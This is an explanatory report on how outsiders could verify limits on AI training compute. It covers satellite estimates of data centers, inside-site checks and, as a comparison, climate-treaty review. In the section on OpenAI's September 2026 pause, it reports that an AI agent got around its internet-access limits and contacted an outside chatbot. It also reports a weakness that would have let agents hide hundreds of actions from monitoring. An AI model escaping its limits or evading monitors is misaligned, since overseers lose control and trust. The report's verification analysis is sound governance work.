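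The compute estimate is less secure because it rests on two assumptions that satellite images can't check. Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by about 76%, the reported share of server racks in use in the surrounding district. If Huawei had filled every rack at its own site, the three buildings would hold the equivalent of about 107,000 H100s instead of 81,000. The study also infers which chips the buildings hold from Huawei's sales, and Xataka gives the result as about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs.

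Local announcements partly make up for the missing permits. A local government reported that Building 2 had completed an acceptance filing around 23 September. Epoch AI allows three more months for installing the servers and expects the building to be operational in late December. The estimate is sensible, but it relies on a statement by local officials, which American analysts could hardly treat as independent evidence in a dispute between the United States and China.

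The start date is also uncertain. Building 5 was not quite finished on 12 May but was running on 18 August, so it could have started at almost any point in those 98 days. It holds the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s, which could perform about 2.7 × 10^26 operations in that time at 40% of their 8-bit peak. This is 27 times the EU's threshold for a single model. More frequent images would narrow the range of possible start dates.

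Horinger may not be the largest Chinese site in the database. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* covers another campus in Inner Mongolia, with an estimated 221 megawatts and the equivalent of 123,000 H100s. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, "possibly" owns and uses the chips there. Satellite images could support a fairly detailed estimate of the site's power without establishing whose chips the power was for.

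### Checking announcements and permits

Outsiders can also compare satellite images with what companies have said about their sites. The Federation of American Scientists did this for a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The builder, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the previous day showed that work had started. In April 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. But an image from that month showed unfinished foundations, and what looked like the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Still, it first promised to open the data center by the third quarter of 2025, and later moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

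Khazna's announcement made the project look further along than it was. Someone verifying limits on AI would worry more about a company that had built more than it admitted. The guide's other case, xAI's original Colossus site in Memphis, is closer to that situation. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra ones. It received approval for 15 permanent turbines in July, and an image from October showed 12.

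The photographs came from a hired plane, though the guide argues that satellite images would have worked too. The check succeeded because the permit contained a number and the turbines stood outdoors, where anyone flying over could count them. A permit for 15,000 chips would be much harder to check from the air.

The same site shows that power estimates can be rough. Epoch's figures for Colossus ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, which the Federation of American Scientists considers consistent with the published 300. The guide got closer by comparing substations. One looked about the same size as another that the local utility had planned at 150 megawatts, so the guide assumed it could also supply 150. The utility had also announced another 150 megawatts for the site. This agreement is encouraging, but it wasn't a blind test because the announcement came months before the date of the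 image.

### How much of the world's computing do trackers cover?

The share of the world's AI computing in public databases has grown considerably:

| Date | Database | Contents | Estimated share of world AI computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | About 500 systems | 10–20% |
| November 2025 | Epoch AI, first edition | 13 US sites | About 15% |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | 86 sites | 44% |
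| December 2026 | Epoch AI | Not stated | 46% (90% interval: 30–79%) |

The first row has a different basis from the others. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* collected systems mainly from company announcements and other public reports, and compared their total performance with estimates of chip production and sales. It included any system that had at least 1% of the leading system's performance when it began operating. Epoch's newer database uses satellite images and permits to check each site's capacity. Its first edition covered about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents (H100e) that customers had received by late 2025, which explains why Koopmanschap and Barten could link only 15% of the world's AI compute to a building.

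Coverage then roughly tripled in ten months, presumably partly because sites already in the database grew. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* listed 75 sites at the start of August, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 86 for mid-September.

The current interval is very wide because nobody knows the world total precisely. The computing outside the database could be anywhere from about a quarter of what is in it, if coverage is 79%, to more than twice as much, if coverage is 30%. Most of the missing computing is probably not secret, since Epoch AI mostly limits the database to sites that opened in 2024 or later and gives priority to large ones.

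Coverage of China is much thinner. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which uses Epoch's data, points out that only three of the 86 sites are Chinese. Horinger and Ulanqab together account for about 204,000 H100e, or a ninth of ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside the country. Adding up the sites to compare the two countries would therefore overstate America's lead. This is a problem for an agreement between the United States and China, which would need good data on both.

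Other trackers count different things, so their totals are not directly comparable with Epoch's. *AI data center build advances at full speed* (Arnold, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm BloombergNEF that over 23 gigawatts of data-center capacity was under construction at the end of September 2025, for all uses, not just AI. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) covers proposals for sites above 100 megawatts, some of which developers may never build. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes a database of planned US projects, which developers often file under the names of obscure holding companies, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC.

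The research firm SemiAnalysis has a model that also uses satellite images and may be the closest rival to Epoch's. It sells the model to companies for uses such as forecasting. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the model is not public, so outsiders cannot compare the two sets of estimates site by site. The guide is not a fully independent check on Epoch, because its author helped analyze images for Epoch's database.

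Estimates also change between editions of the same database. One edition of Epoch AI's directory lists Colossus 2 with 946 megawatts and 1.11 million H100e, while another lists 1,246 megawatts and 1.475 million. The Horinger study's headline finding, that the site has 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, fits the lower figure. With the higher one, the share would be 5.5%. A verifier using such figures would need to state in each update how much of the change came from new equipment and how much from a new estimate, as compilers of emissions inventories do when they recalculate earlier years.

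### How small a data center can outsiders find?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100e, if nobody is trying to hide them. Sites of this size need cooling towers or large chiller plants that would be unusual on an ordinary building with the same floor area. At 1 megawatt, the cooling equipment resembles that of many hospitals and hotels. At 0.1 megawatts, the whole facility could fit in a shipping container.

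The evidence for the 10-megawatt boundary is thin. It comes from a single image classifier, a program that judges whether a picture shows a data center. The classifier recognized every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). Four misses are too few to show where detection starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure comes from one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

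Some buildings above the boundary are also exceptions. Epoch AI reports that Amazon's standard data-center building has no obvious external fans, although it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as servers use more power in the same space.

Finding data centers across a whole country is harder than recognizing one in an image. Suppose a country has 200,000 large buildings and a classifier wrongly flags 1% of them. Analysts would have to rule out 2,000 ordinary buildings to find a few undeclared data centers. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding unknown sites, but better for following construction at known ones. That difficulty may explain why Epoch AI describes sites below 100 megawatts, ten times the classifier's limit, as harder to find. Epoch's searches usually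 depend on someone having mentioned the site, and smaller projects attract less attention.

The size limit matters because a small site can still do a lot of computing. The illustrative run of 3.1 × 10^25 operations, three times the EU's threshold, used 10,000 chips for 90 days. A site with 1,000 of the same chips could reach the threshold in under ten months. Satellite searches are therefore much more useful for enforcing a high limit on training than a low one.

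Deliberate concealment makes sites even harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 100,000 H100e would be difficult to hide, but that nobody could confidently rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They describe this part of their analysis as very uncertain. Outside researchers have tested their methods mostly on companies that announced their data centers and applied for permits, so their results are weak evidence of how well those methods would find a site that a government wanted to keep secret.

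Heat and electricity could provide additional evidence. The Federation of American Scientists suggests testing thermal satellites on data centers. One such satellite, HotSat-2, launched in March 2026 and can distinguish features about 3.5 meters across. Thermal images might show whether a finished building was running, which is often unclear from ordinary pictures.

Electricity records could help verifiers find data centers, which tend to use power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A utility would notice a constant load of 10 megawatts, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines can look similar. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts. Power records could therefore produce a list of places to inspect, but a foreign verifier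 would need the country's utilities to provide the records.

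## Can anyone outside tell what the chips are used for?

Even a verifier who had located every chip could not tell from the buildings, cooling and power supply whether a site was training a model, serving customers or running experiments. The company using the chips can also change without the site looking any different, as when Anthropic began renting Colossus 1 from SpaceX.

A coal plant is easier to interpret than a data centre, because a tonne of coal gives off about the same amount of carbon dioxide whatever the electricity is for. AI chips do mostly the same kind of arithmetic in training and inference, but during training they also calculate changes to the model's weights, which stay fixed during inference, and keep exchanging those changes with each other. Someone with access to the chips or the cables between them could detect this difference, but a satellite could not.

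### A training pause seen from outside

OpenAI's pause in September 2026 is a useful test case. On 20 September, an AI agent in a training run got around the limits on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. Tool use includes running code and searching for information. It was the company's second pause in three months.

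Suppose the pause freed 100,000 H100s for 11 days. At full load, they need about 140 megawatts. The table compares what a verifier would find in three situations, assuming idle servers draw a quarter of their full power. The numbers are invented.

| Evidence | Chips left idle | Chips moved to serving customers | Training secretly continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
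| Satellite images | Many fans stop | Fans keep turning | Fans keep turning |
| Electricity over 11 days | About 9 GWh | Up to about 37 GWh | About 37 GWh |
| Power readings every second | Low and steady | Follow customers' demand | Rise and fall with the steps of the run |
| Complete job records | No jobs | Inference jobs | Training jobs, unless someone falsified the records |

An outsider could not tell from chip counts or satellite images whether the chips had switched from training to inference. Electricity use would at least show whether they had gone idle, but only with frequent readings. Eleven idle days would cut the site's electricity use by more than a quarter that month but by only about 2% that year, so the EU's annual reports and the proposed US survey would be of little help.

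Power readings taken every second could reveal more. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate and then exchange results in step, so their power draw rises and falls together. During inference, power draw follows customer demand, which usually drops at night. This difference is least helpful for identifying reinforcement learning, a large part of what OpenAI paused. Much of that training consists of generating attempts at tasks, so the chips' power draw may look much the same as when they serve customers.

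Even proof that a site was training a model would not have shown that OpenAI broke its commitment, since the pause covered only its most capable models. During the earlier pause in August, OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and said the pause "did not halt all research". The September pause also involved a good deal of computing. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes using the company's strongest models to attack its own defenses, so a verifier could have found those models running without any violation.

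To confirm the pause, a verifier would need a complete list of the sites that OpenAI used, including rented ones, and job records that accounted for all their chip-hours and identified the model behind each job. OpenAI could also have given the verifier a fingerprint of each paused model, a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if any weight changes. If the codes matched at the start and end of the pause, nobody had trained that copy. But OpenAI could have trained another copy, so the verifier would still need to account for the chip-hours.

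### How the pause ended

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For those 22 days, anyone relying on the company's public statements would have thought the pause was still in force. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports an 11-day pause, apparently counted from the day OpenAI stopped the first run. The company paused its other work later, by 25 September at the latest, so the full pause lasted between 6 and 11 days.

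These dates come from OpenAI. Two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, had reviewed its internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this.

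OpenAI has since built Control Room, a system that could make a future pause easier to check. The system gives every research job an identifier, and a model must get its permission before generating anything, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report. OpenAI can stop a job within 35 seconds and keeps checking for models that run outside the system. A record of these permissions would be close to the job records a verifier needs.

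But OpenAI controls the record. *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* (Trager, 2025) distinguishes a developer checking a system it controls from an outsider checking a system somebody else runs. The outsider faces all the developer's technical problems and must also establish that the evidence is genuine. Control Room helps mainly with the developer's task.

In November, OpenAI agreed to give four outside organizations access to its models, code, monitoring systems and staff. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. METR may therefore be able to tell whether that run has stopped, although the agreement is about safety, not auditing pauses. California has also sued OpenAI over its safety record, and a court could order the company to produce internal documents.

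One claim by Anthropic is even harder to check. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date. Perfect job records would show when training started, but not when it would otherwise have started. The Clean Development Mechanism had a similar problem, because its credits depended on what a project would have emitted without the scheme.

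Anthropic's October stock-market filing is some evidence for the delay. It mentioned a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement there could have legal consequences. Tech Trenches therefore believes that something was delayed. For future claims of this kind, a developer could confidentially file its planned start date with a regulator before deciding on any delay.

### Checking the work from inside the site

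Inspections could start sooner than other methods of verification. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras to check that the chips stay there. But without special tools, inspectors can learn almost nothing about a server's calculations by standing beside it, so they would probably learn more about its use from the staff.

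Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programs relatively simple, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If 200 people knew and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 87%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. The true chances could be much lower in a country that punishes informants harshly.

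Power meters inside the site could test whether the job records are complete. The 20,000 chips in the earlier example have 43.2 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the records show the chips were busy 80% of the time but the meter readings suggest 95%, the operator has about 6.5 million chip-hours to explain. This test works only if the verifier can predict how much power each declared job should use. Identifying a job from its power use alone is harder still. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult if a government is trying to disguise the work, although temporary access to the code would help by giving the verifier labeled examples.

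A network tap copies the data passing between chips so that the verifier can compare it with the declared work. Some versions could be added to existing clusters, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware next to the chips. A related proposal is to put a secure processor beside each chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and limit which other chips it connects to. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

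The chips could also keep the records themselves. In an attested log, the chip signs each entry with a secret key, so a verifier can confirm that the entry came from that chip and that nobody altered it afterward. But anyone who extracted the key could forge entries. A country might also distrust chips designed by a rival's company. Some of the necessary security features are already common, but owners might have to replace chips that lack strong enough protection. Replacing 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, for example, would cost $3 billion.

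Finally, compute accounting can include re-running random samples of the declared work in a trusted facility. If a share *f* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* random samples, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

Suppose a forbidden run used 10 million of the 43.2 million chip-hours, and the operator hid it with false records. About 23% of the records would then be false, and 12 samples would give a 96% chance of catching at least one false record. If each sample covered one hour of the whole cluster, a trusted facility with 1,000 similar chips could re-run all 12 in 10 days. If only 1% of the records were false, the verifier would need about 300 samples for a similar chance, and re-running them would take 250 days.

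The formula is only right if a re-run always exposes a false record, which is optimistic. Chips round their results, and the rounding can depend on the order in which they add numbers, so an honest re-run may not match exactly. The verifier therefore has to tolerate small differences, and a cheat might exploit that tolerance. Baker and colleagues also warn that an operator could design code and data to fool this kind of test.

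| Method | Access it needs | Readiness | Main cost or obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Entry to the site | Usable now | Shows where chips are, not what they do |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Staff | Largely ready | Depends on people's willingness to talk |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Equipment inside the site | Needs research | New sensors, and a trusted facility for the analysis |
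| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Needs research | Strongest versions need new hardware |
| Attested logs | The chips' built-in security features | Partly available | Insecure chips may need replacing |
| Re-running samples | Code, data and weights | Needs research | A facility that both sides trust |

The ratings are expert judgments, not measured error rates, so there is no equivalent yet of the percentage uncertainties in an emissions inventory. They are based on Baker and colleagues, who drew on published research and 18 interviews, and on Scher and Thiergart.

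Another option is to make forbidden training impractical instead of detecting it. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a cluster into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group but very slow ones to the outside. Text takes up little data, so each group could still serve customers. But to train a model with 100 billion parameters together, at two bytes per adjustment, the groups would have to exchange 200 gigabytes at every training step. At 10 megabytes a second, that would take over five hours, and a large run has many thousands of steps.

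This would suit a developer that claimed to have moved its chips from training to inference. A single group of 128 H100s would perform only about 4 × 10^23 operations in 90 days at 40% of its 16-bit peak, or 4% of the EU's threshold. But the limit would have to account for training methods that exchange adjustments less often. If a developer exchanged them only once every 500 steps, the average delay would fall to 40 seconds a step.

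### Keeping secrets during an inspection

Most of these checks could expose information that a company or government wants to protect, such as a model's weights, its training data or customers' messages. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a way to limit what the verifier learns. Network taps record traffic between the servers. The operator commits to its records by giving the verifier fingerprints of them, but keeps the records themselves.

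Later, the verifier picks some of the records at random, and the operator has to load them into a secure computer. If the operator has altered them, the fingerprints no longer match. The computer re-runs the work and releases only an answer in a format that both sides agreed on beforehand, such as "matches the declaration". The operator can't predict which records the verifier will choose, so it has to keep all of them accurate.

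The verifier has to trust this computer to give accurate answers, and the operator has to trust it to reveal nothing else. The proposal relies on physical monitoring and on repeating the calculations on separate equipment. Some current Nvidia chips offer confidential computing, which hides data even from the machine's owner, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced government.

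For now, companies protect their secrets mainly through contracts. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes the terms for Apollo Research, one of the four organizations OpenAI has admitted. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal. These terms are reasonable for a company that wants to be checked, but a rival government is unlikely to accept them as proof.

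### Is there anything to measure?

A smokestack monitor also needs the operator's cooperation. Large US power plants have instruments in their stacks that measure gas concentrations and exhaust flow. If a stack releases 1 million cubic meters of gas an hour (at 0°C and normal pressure) and 12% of it is carbon dioxide, the plant emits about 235 tonnes of CO2 an hour. The operator maintains the instruments, but testers regularly check them against a separate set. When readings are missing, the plant must generally substitute high values, so it doesn't benefit from a broken instrument.

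A plant's emissions readings measure the regulated quantity itself. They also reveal when the plant was running and roughly how hard, which is commercially sensitive but does not show competitors how to copy its process. A power meter in a data center would reveal about as little, but electricity use is not what a rule against training a certain model restricts. The evidence that would settle whether a developer broke that rule is in its code, data and weights, which it most wants to keep secret.

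Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes how arms inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish the Soviet SS-20 missile, which a treaty banned, from the SS-25, which it did not ban and which had an identical first stage. The article argues that AI has "no comparable signal to read" and that no instrument can show whether a model will escalate a conflict or disobey an order.

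This is a strong argument about how a model will behave, but a weaker one about what a data center is doing. The article itself accepts that computing leaves "a measurable footprint" that states could monitor. The neutron measurements also required inspectors to get close to the missiles, under procedures both sides had negotiated.

Harack and colleagues estimate that states could probably verify rules on data-center computation after about five years of serious effort. This estimate is therefore compatible with much of the skeptical view, since verifiers would create the evidence with the operator's help rather than detect a revealing signal from outside the building.

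The work is at an early stage. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that over 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss confidential computing, sensors and re-running work. Much of the discussion was about making these methods work under real-world conditions. If the serious effort began when Harack and colleagues published their report, five years would end in mid-2030. A pause agreed in 2027 would have to rely mostly on inspectors, employees and whatever records the developers were willing to show.

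## Does expert review without penalties improve reporting?

Records that developers agree to show are useful only if someone competent reads them and asks about the gaps. Countries' emissions reports get this kind of review under the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. Experts examine each report and publish recommendations, and other governments then question the country in public. Nobody can fine a country for a bad report or change its figures.

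Every two years, countries submit a "biennial transparency report" that contains their national inventory and describes their progress toward the climate targets they set for themselves. Developed countries also report the climate aid they give.

### A review, step by step

The secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) chooses each review team from experts that governments nominate. Nobody reviews their own country. Two lead reviewers run the team, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Technical reviews advance climate transparency, reporting capacity* reports that 225 experts took part in 29 reviews in the first half of 2025, or about eight per review.

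Most of those reviews took place in the country being reviewed. PATPA's *Technical Expert Review* (2026), a set of workshop slides, lists three other formats. In a centralized review, the team meets in one place and usually covers several countries. In a desk review, the experts work remotely. In a simplified review, the secretariat checks an inventory for completeness and consistency.

Suppose a country has left methane from wastewater out of its inventory without explanation. The review team reads the country's report and sends questions some weeks before the review. The country may supply the missing data or explain that it has none. During the review week, the team discusses the answers with the people who compiled the inventory. It then sends the country a draft review report and allows a month for comments, or up to three months for a developing country that needs more time. The team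 considers the comments but is responsible for the final text.

The published report would contain a "recommendation" to estimate the missing methane, because the rules require that estimate. If the country had omitted something optional, the team could only offer an "encouragement". The team also lists the help, such as training or a better database, that a developing country would need to fix its problems. The country is supposed to act on the recommendations in its next report, two years later.

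The public session comes last. For the June 2026 session, governments could submit written questions from 8 March to 8 April, and most countries had until 8 May to answer, according to UNFCCC's *Third working group session of the Facilitative, Multilateral Consideration of Progress (FMCP3)* (2026). Thirty-seven countries then presented their reports in Bonn. They had received 148 questions from 25 governments, and about half the questions concerned climate policies and targets, according to UNFCCC's *Record number of countries present climate progress through transparency reports* (2026). That is an average of four questions per country, and Bhutan, Latvia, Lithuania and Uruguay received none. This questioning is mild, though the answers are public and anyone can watch the session online.

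### What reviewers may not judge

The Paris Agreement requires the review to be "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive". Facilitative means that the review team should help the country report better. Non-intrusive means that the team works with what the country gives it and can't demand a cement factory's fuel bills or search for a factory that the inventory omits. Non-punitive means that the findings don't lead to a penalty.

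The rules also stop reviewers from judging whether a target is ambitious enough or whether a country's policies are adequate. If a developing country says it lacks the capacity to meet a requirement, reviewers have to accept this.

These limits also apply to targets with conditions, such as a country's promise to make deeper cuts if it receives foreign aid. UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026) says reviewers must ask the country whether the aid arrived and should not assess this themselves. If the country says its conditions remain unmet, the reviewers normally do not assess progress toward that target.

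### The record so far

*Transparency Outlook* (Jigme, 2026), a set of slides from February, gives the secretariat's figures for the first round of reports. The latest count is in *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (UNFCCC, 2026), a draft text from COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya in November.

| First round of reports | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports submitted | 129 | 140 |
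| Expert reviews | 50 (in 2025) | 112 |
| Countries in the public session | 12 (in 2025) | 80 |

COP31 ended without adopting the draft. But Down To Earth's *After COP31 failure, UN climate chief calls for overhaul of climate diplomacy* reports that the dispute was mainly about fossil fuels, finance and the warming limit. There is therefore no particular reason to doubt the counts.

About seven in ten parties to the agreement have submitted a first report, which was due at the end of 2024. The poorest countries and small island states may report when they choose, so not all the parties that haven't reported are late. Reviews have sped up considerably.

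Review reports are slower to be published. UNFCCC (2025) counted one published review report for developing countries at the end of May 2025, and UNFCCC (2026) counted 17 a year later, by which time 91 developing countries had submitted reports. For about four-fifths of those countries, outsiders could read the country's report but not the experts' review of it.

The second reports are due on 31 December 2026. By 20 May, nearly 40 parties had filed new inventories, but none had filed the rest of the report, according to UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* (2026). Colombia has since become the first to submit a complete report. The Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026) announced Azerbaijan's in November.

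The review system may struggle to keep up. The counts imply about 62 reviews between January and mid-November 2026, or around 70 a year. If 140 countries submit second reports, reviewers will have 168 reports to review, including 28 leftover first reports. That would take about 2.4 years at the current pace, but the third reports are due after two years. The secretariat could shorten this by using lighter formats. In May, it held its first centralized review for a group of the poorest countries, in Rwanda.

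The main constraints the lead reviewers mention are money and staff. The secretariat's plans for 2027 depend on extra contributions from governments, and experts need their employers to release them from their normal work for the whole process. UNFCCC's *Lead reviewers strengthen guidance for transparency report reviews* (2026) acknowledges that teams have also applied the rules differently, particularly when considering progress toward targets. In May, the lead reviewers agreed on guidance for eight disputed issues but could not settle two others.

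*Lessons Learned from first Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025), from the German development agency GIZ, also records complaints from countries, raised at a meeting of about 80 practitioners. Some said the reviews were too slow and that reviewers asked more questions than small countries could answer in time. They also said that reviewers did not always know the rules well, and that the public session could come so late that a country was already writing its next report. These are opinions from people who have to answer the questions, but the publication figures support the complaint about speed.

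### Kyoto's penalties and the Paris committee

Reviewers had more power under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set binding emission limits for developed countries and let them trade allowances. If part of an inventory was missing or did not follow IPCC methods, and the country failed to correct it, reviewers could calculate a replacement figure, called an adjustment. They chose a cautious value so that a country could not gain by leaving data out.

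Suppose the country with the missing wastewater methane had reported total emissions of 50 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent. Reviewers might have estimated the missing emissions at 3 million tonnes and raised this to 3.6 million for caution. The adjustment would be 7.2% of the reported total. An adjustment above 7% in a single year put the country's right to trade at risk.

The enforcement branch of the protocol's compliance committee decided on suspensions. It suspended Greece's trading rights in April 2008 over weaknesses in its system for compiling inventories, and restored them that November after Greece improved the system. Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania later lost their trading rights too, and each regained them within a year.

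These cases suggest that a penalty can get a reporting system repaired quickly. However, there were only a few cases, and the suspended countries had something to lose, since several had surplus allowances to sell. Kyoto was less successful with a country that expected to miss its limit. A country that exceeded its limit was supposed to make up 1.3 times the excess in the next period. Canada, whose emissions were far above its limit, announced its withdrawal in December 2011 and never had to make up the excess.

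The Paris Agreement has a compliance committee but no enforcement branch. The committee can open a case on its own initiative when a country has clearly failed to meet a requirement, such as submitting a mandatory report. The secretariat therefore gives the committee up-to-date information on which countries have submitted their targets and reports, according to UNFCCC (2025).

A badly wrong report is harder for the committee to deal with than a missing one. The committee can act only on "significant and persistent inconsistencies" with the reporting rules, and only with the country's consent. It must rely on the reviewers' recommendations and the country's comments. When it does act, it can only discuss the problem, help the country find support or recommend a plan.

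The committee has also not settled what "significant and persistent" means. In May 2026, the lead reviewers were still discussing how to help the committee identify criteria. A persistent fault presumably has to appear in at least two reports, so the committee can hardly use this power until reviewers have finished the second round.

### Have the reports become better?

Countries mostly say that their reporting has improved. In UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026), more than 20 countries describe better data collection, methods and quality checks. Practitioners at the GIZ meeting mentioned more recent data and greater use of higher-tier methods. For many developing countries, the first report also included their first comprehensive document explaining the inventory.

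The review can have caused little of this improvement, because many developing countries had not been reviewed by June 2026. They improved their inventories while preparing the report, often with foreign money and training. Expecting a review may have made them more careful, but nobody has separated that effect from the others. Many countries also relied heavily on international consultants, so some of the improvement could disappear when the contracts end.

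Review probably helps make reports more complete. An expert who has read other countries' inventories will notice an empty cell and can recommend what the compilers should do about it. Many countries say that the review reports helped them understand the rules and find gaps in their capacity. Several practitioners planned to follow the recommendations when preparing their second reports.

Weikmans and Gupta (2021), in *Assessing state compliance with multilateral climate transparency requirements*, developed a method that uses review teams' findings to score developed countries on how fully they met the mandatory reporting requirements. The score can show whether a country followed the rules, but not whether its emissions figure was right. It also depends on review teams judging similar faults consistently, which they have not always done.

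Air measurements are a better test of accuracy, and they are less encouraging. Experts have reviewed the inventories of north-western European countries for about two decades, yet these countries reported far less HFC-23 than the measurements suggest. This gas may be an unusually difficult case. China's correction to its coal consumption figures came from an economic census, not foreign reviewers.

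The second reports will allow a better test of whether review improves reporting. Researchers could count how many recommendations each reviewed country has carried out, then compare its progress with that of the 28 countries whose first reports had no review by November. The comparison would be imperfect because countries that reported late probably have fewer resources, but if both groups filled their gaps equally fast, the review would have added little.

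### Better reports and lower emissions

An accurate report can describe a country that is failing to cut its emissions. Semana's *La cuenta pendiente de Colombia frente al cambio climático* covers Colombia's public session in November 2026. Colombia reported net emissions of 280.1 million tonnes for 2021 and has a 2030 target of 169.4 million, which would require a cut of about 40% in nine years. The report helps journalists and voters see this gap, but the reviewers could not tell Colombia that its policies were too weak.

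Researchers have long doubted that transparency alone would change policy. *Transparency requirements under the Paris Agreement* (Weikmans, van Asselt and Roberts, 2020) considered the reporting and review rules unlikely to lead countries to strengthen their targets. *Transparency in multilateral climate politics* (Gupta and van Asselt, 2019) argued that transparency rules tend to reflect disputes over who should answer to whom instead of resolving them. The ban on judging targets fits this argument, since governments wrote it to protect themselves.

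Governments are more positive. According to UNFCCC (2025), many developed countries say the framework encourages ambition and strengthens accountability. Many countries also credit it with better coordination between ministries and closer tracking of their targets. These effects are plausible and could eventually lower emissions, but they are reported by the governments themselves, and none is a measured change in emissions.

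### Could AI developers review each other?

The nearest equivalent to a biennial report for AI is the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative. The OECD has hosted the framework since February 2025. Companies voluntarily answer questions about how they identify risks, secure their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. It published the first set, from 20 organizations, in April 2025.

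The framework includes reporting, as the Paris system does, but the OECD does not verify companies' answers and no expert panel asks them to explain gaps. The questions are mostly about practices, so there is no compute total to check.

A facilitative review would be fairly easy to add and could catch mistakes. For example, a reviewer might have caught the European Commission's apparent overestimate for a model with 1 billion parameters by asking how many tokens the developer used. An honest company would have little reason to resist such a question, especially if no penalty followed.

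Under the Paris Agreement, experts from one country review another country's reports, but having AI companies review each other would not work as well. A German expert who studies Ghana's landfill data learns nothing that would help Germany compete with Ghana, but a Google engineer who studied OpenAI's chip use, training data and unreleased models would learn a great deal that could help Google. Rivals that discussed their computing plans might also break competition law. The reviewers would therefore have to come from outside the leading companies, although many of the people with the right skills work there.

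Outside evaluators are one solution. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let third-party evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. OpenAI followed in November with the agreement to admit METR, Apollo Research and two other organizations. The table compares this arrangement with the others.

| Arrangement | Who reviews | What reviewers can see | What can follow an unresolved problem |
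|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol | Experts picked by the UN secretariat | The country's report and answers | Adjusted figures; suspension from trading |
| Paris Agreement | Experts picked by the UN secretariat | The country's report and answers | Another recommendation; possibly a discussion with the committee |
| Hiroshima framework | Nobody | Not applicable | Nothing formal |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | Four outside organizations | Models, code, monitoring systems and staff | Publication, within confidentiality terms |

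OpenAI's evaluators can see far more than a Paris review team, but the arrangement is weaker in other ways. It rests on contracts with a single company, whereas the Paris rules are the same for every country and the UN secretariat chooses the team. A reader can compare the review reports on Ghana and Germany, but two AI companies could give their evaluators different tasks. The evaluators also have no general duty to confirm how much compute OpenAI used.

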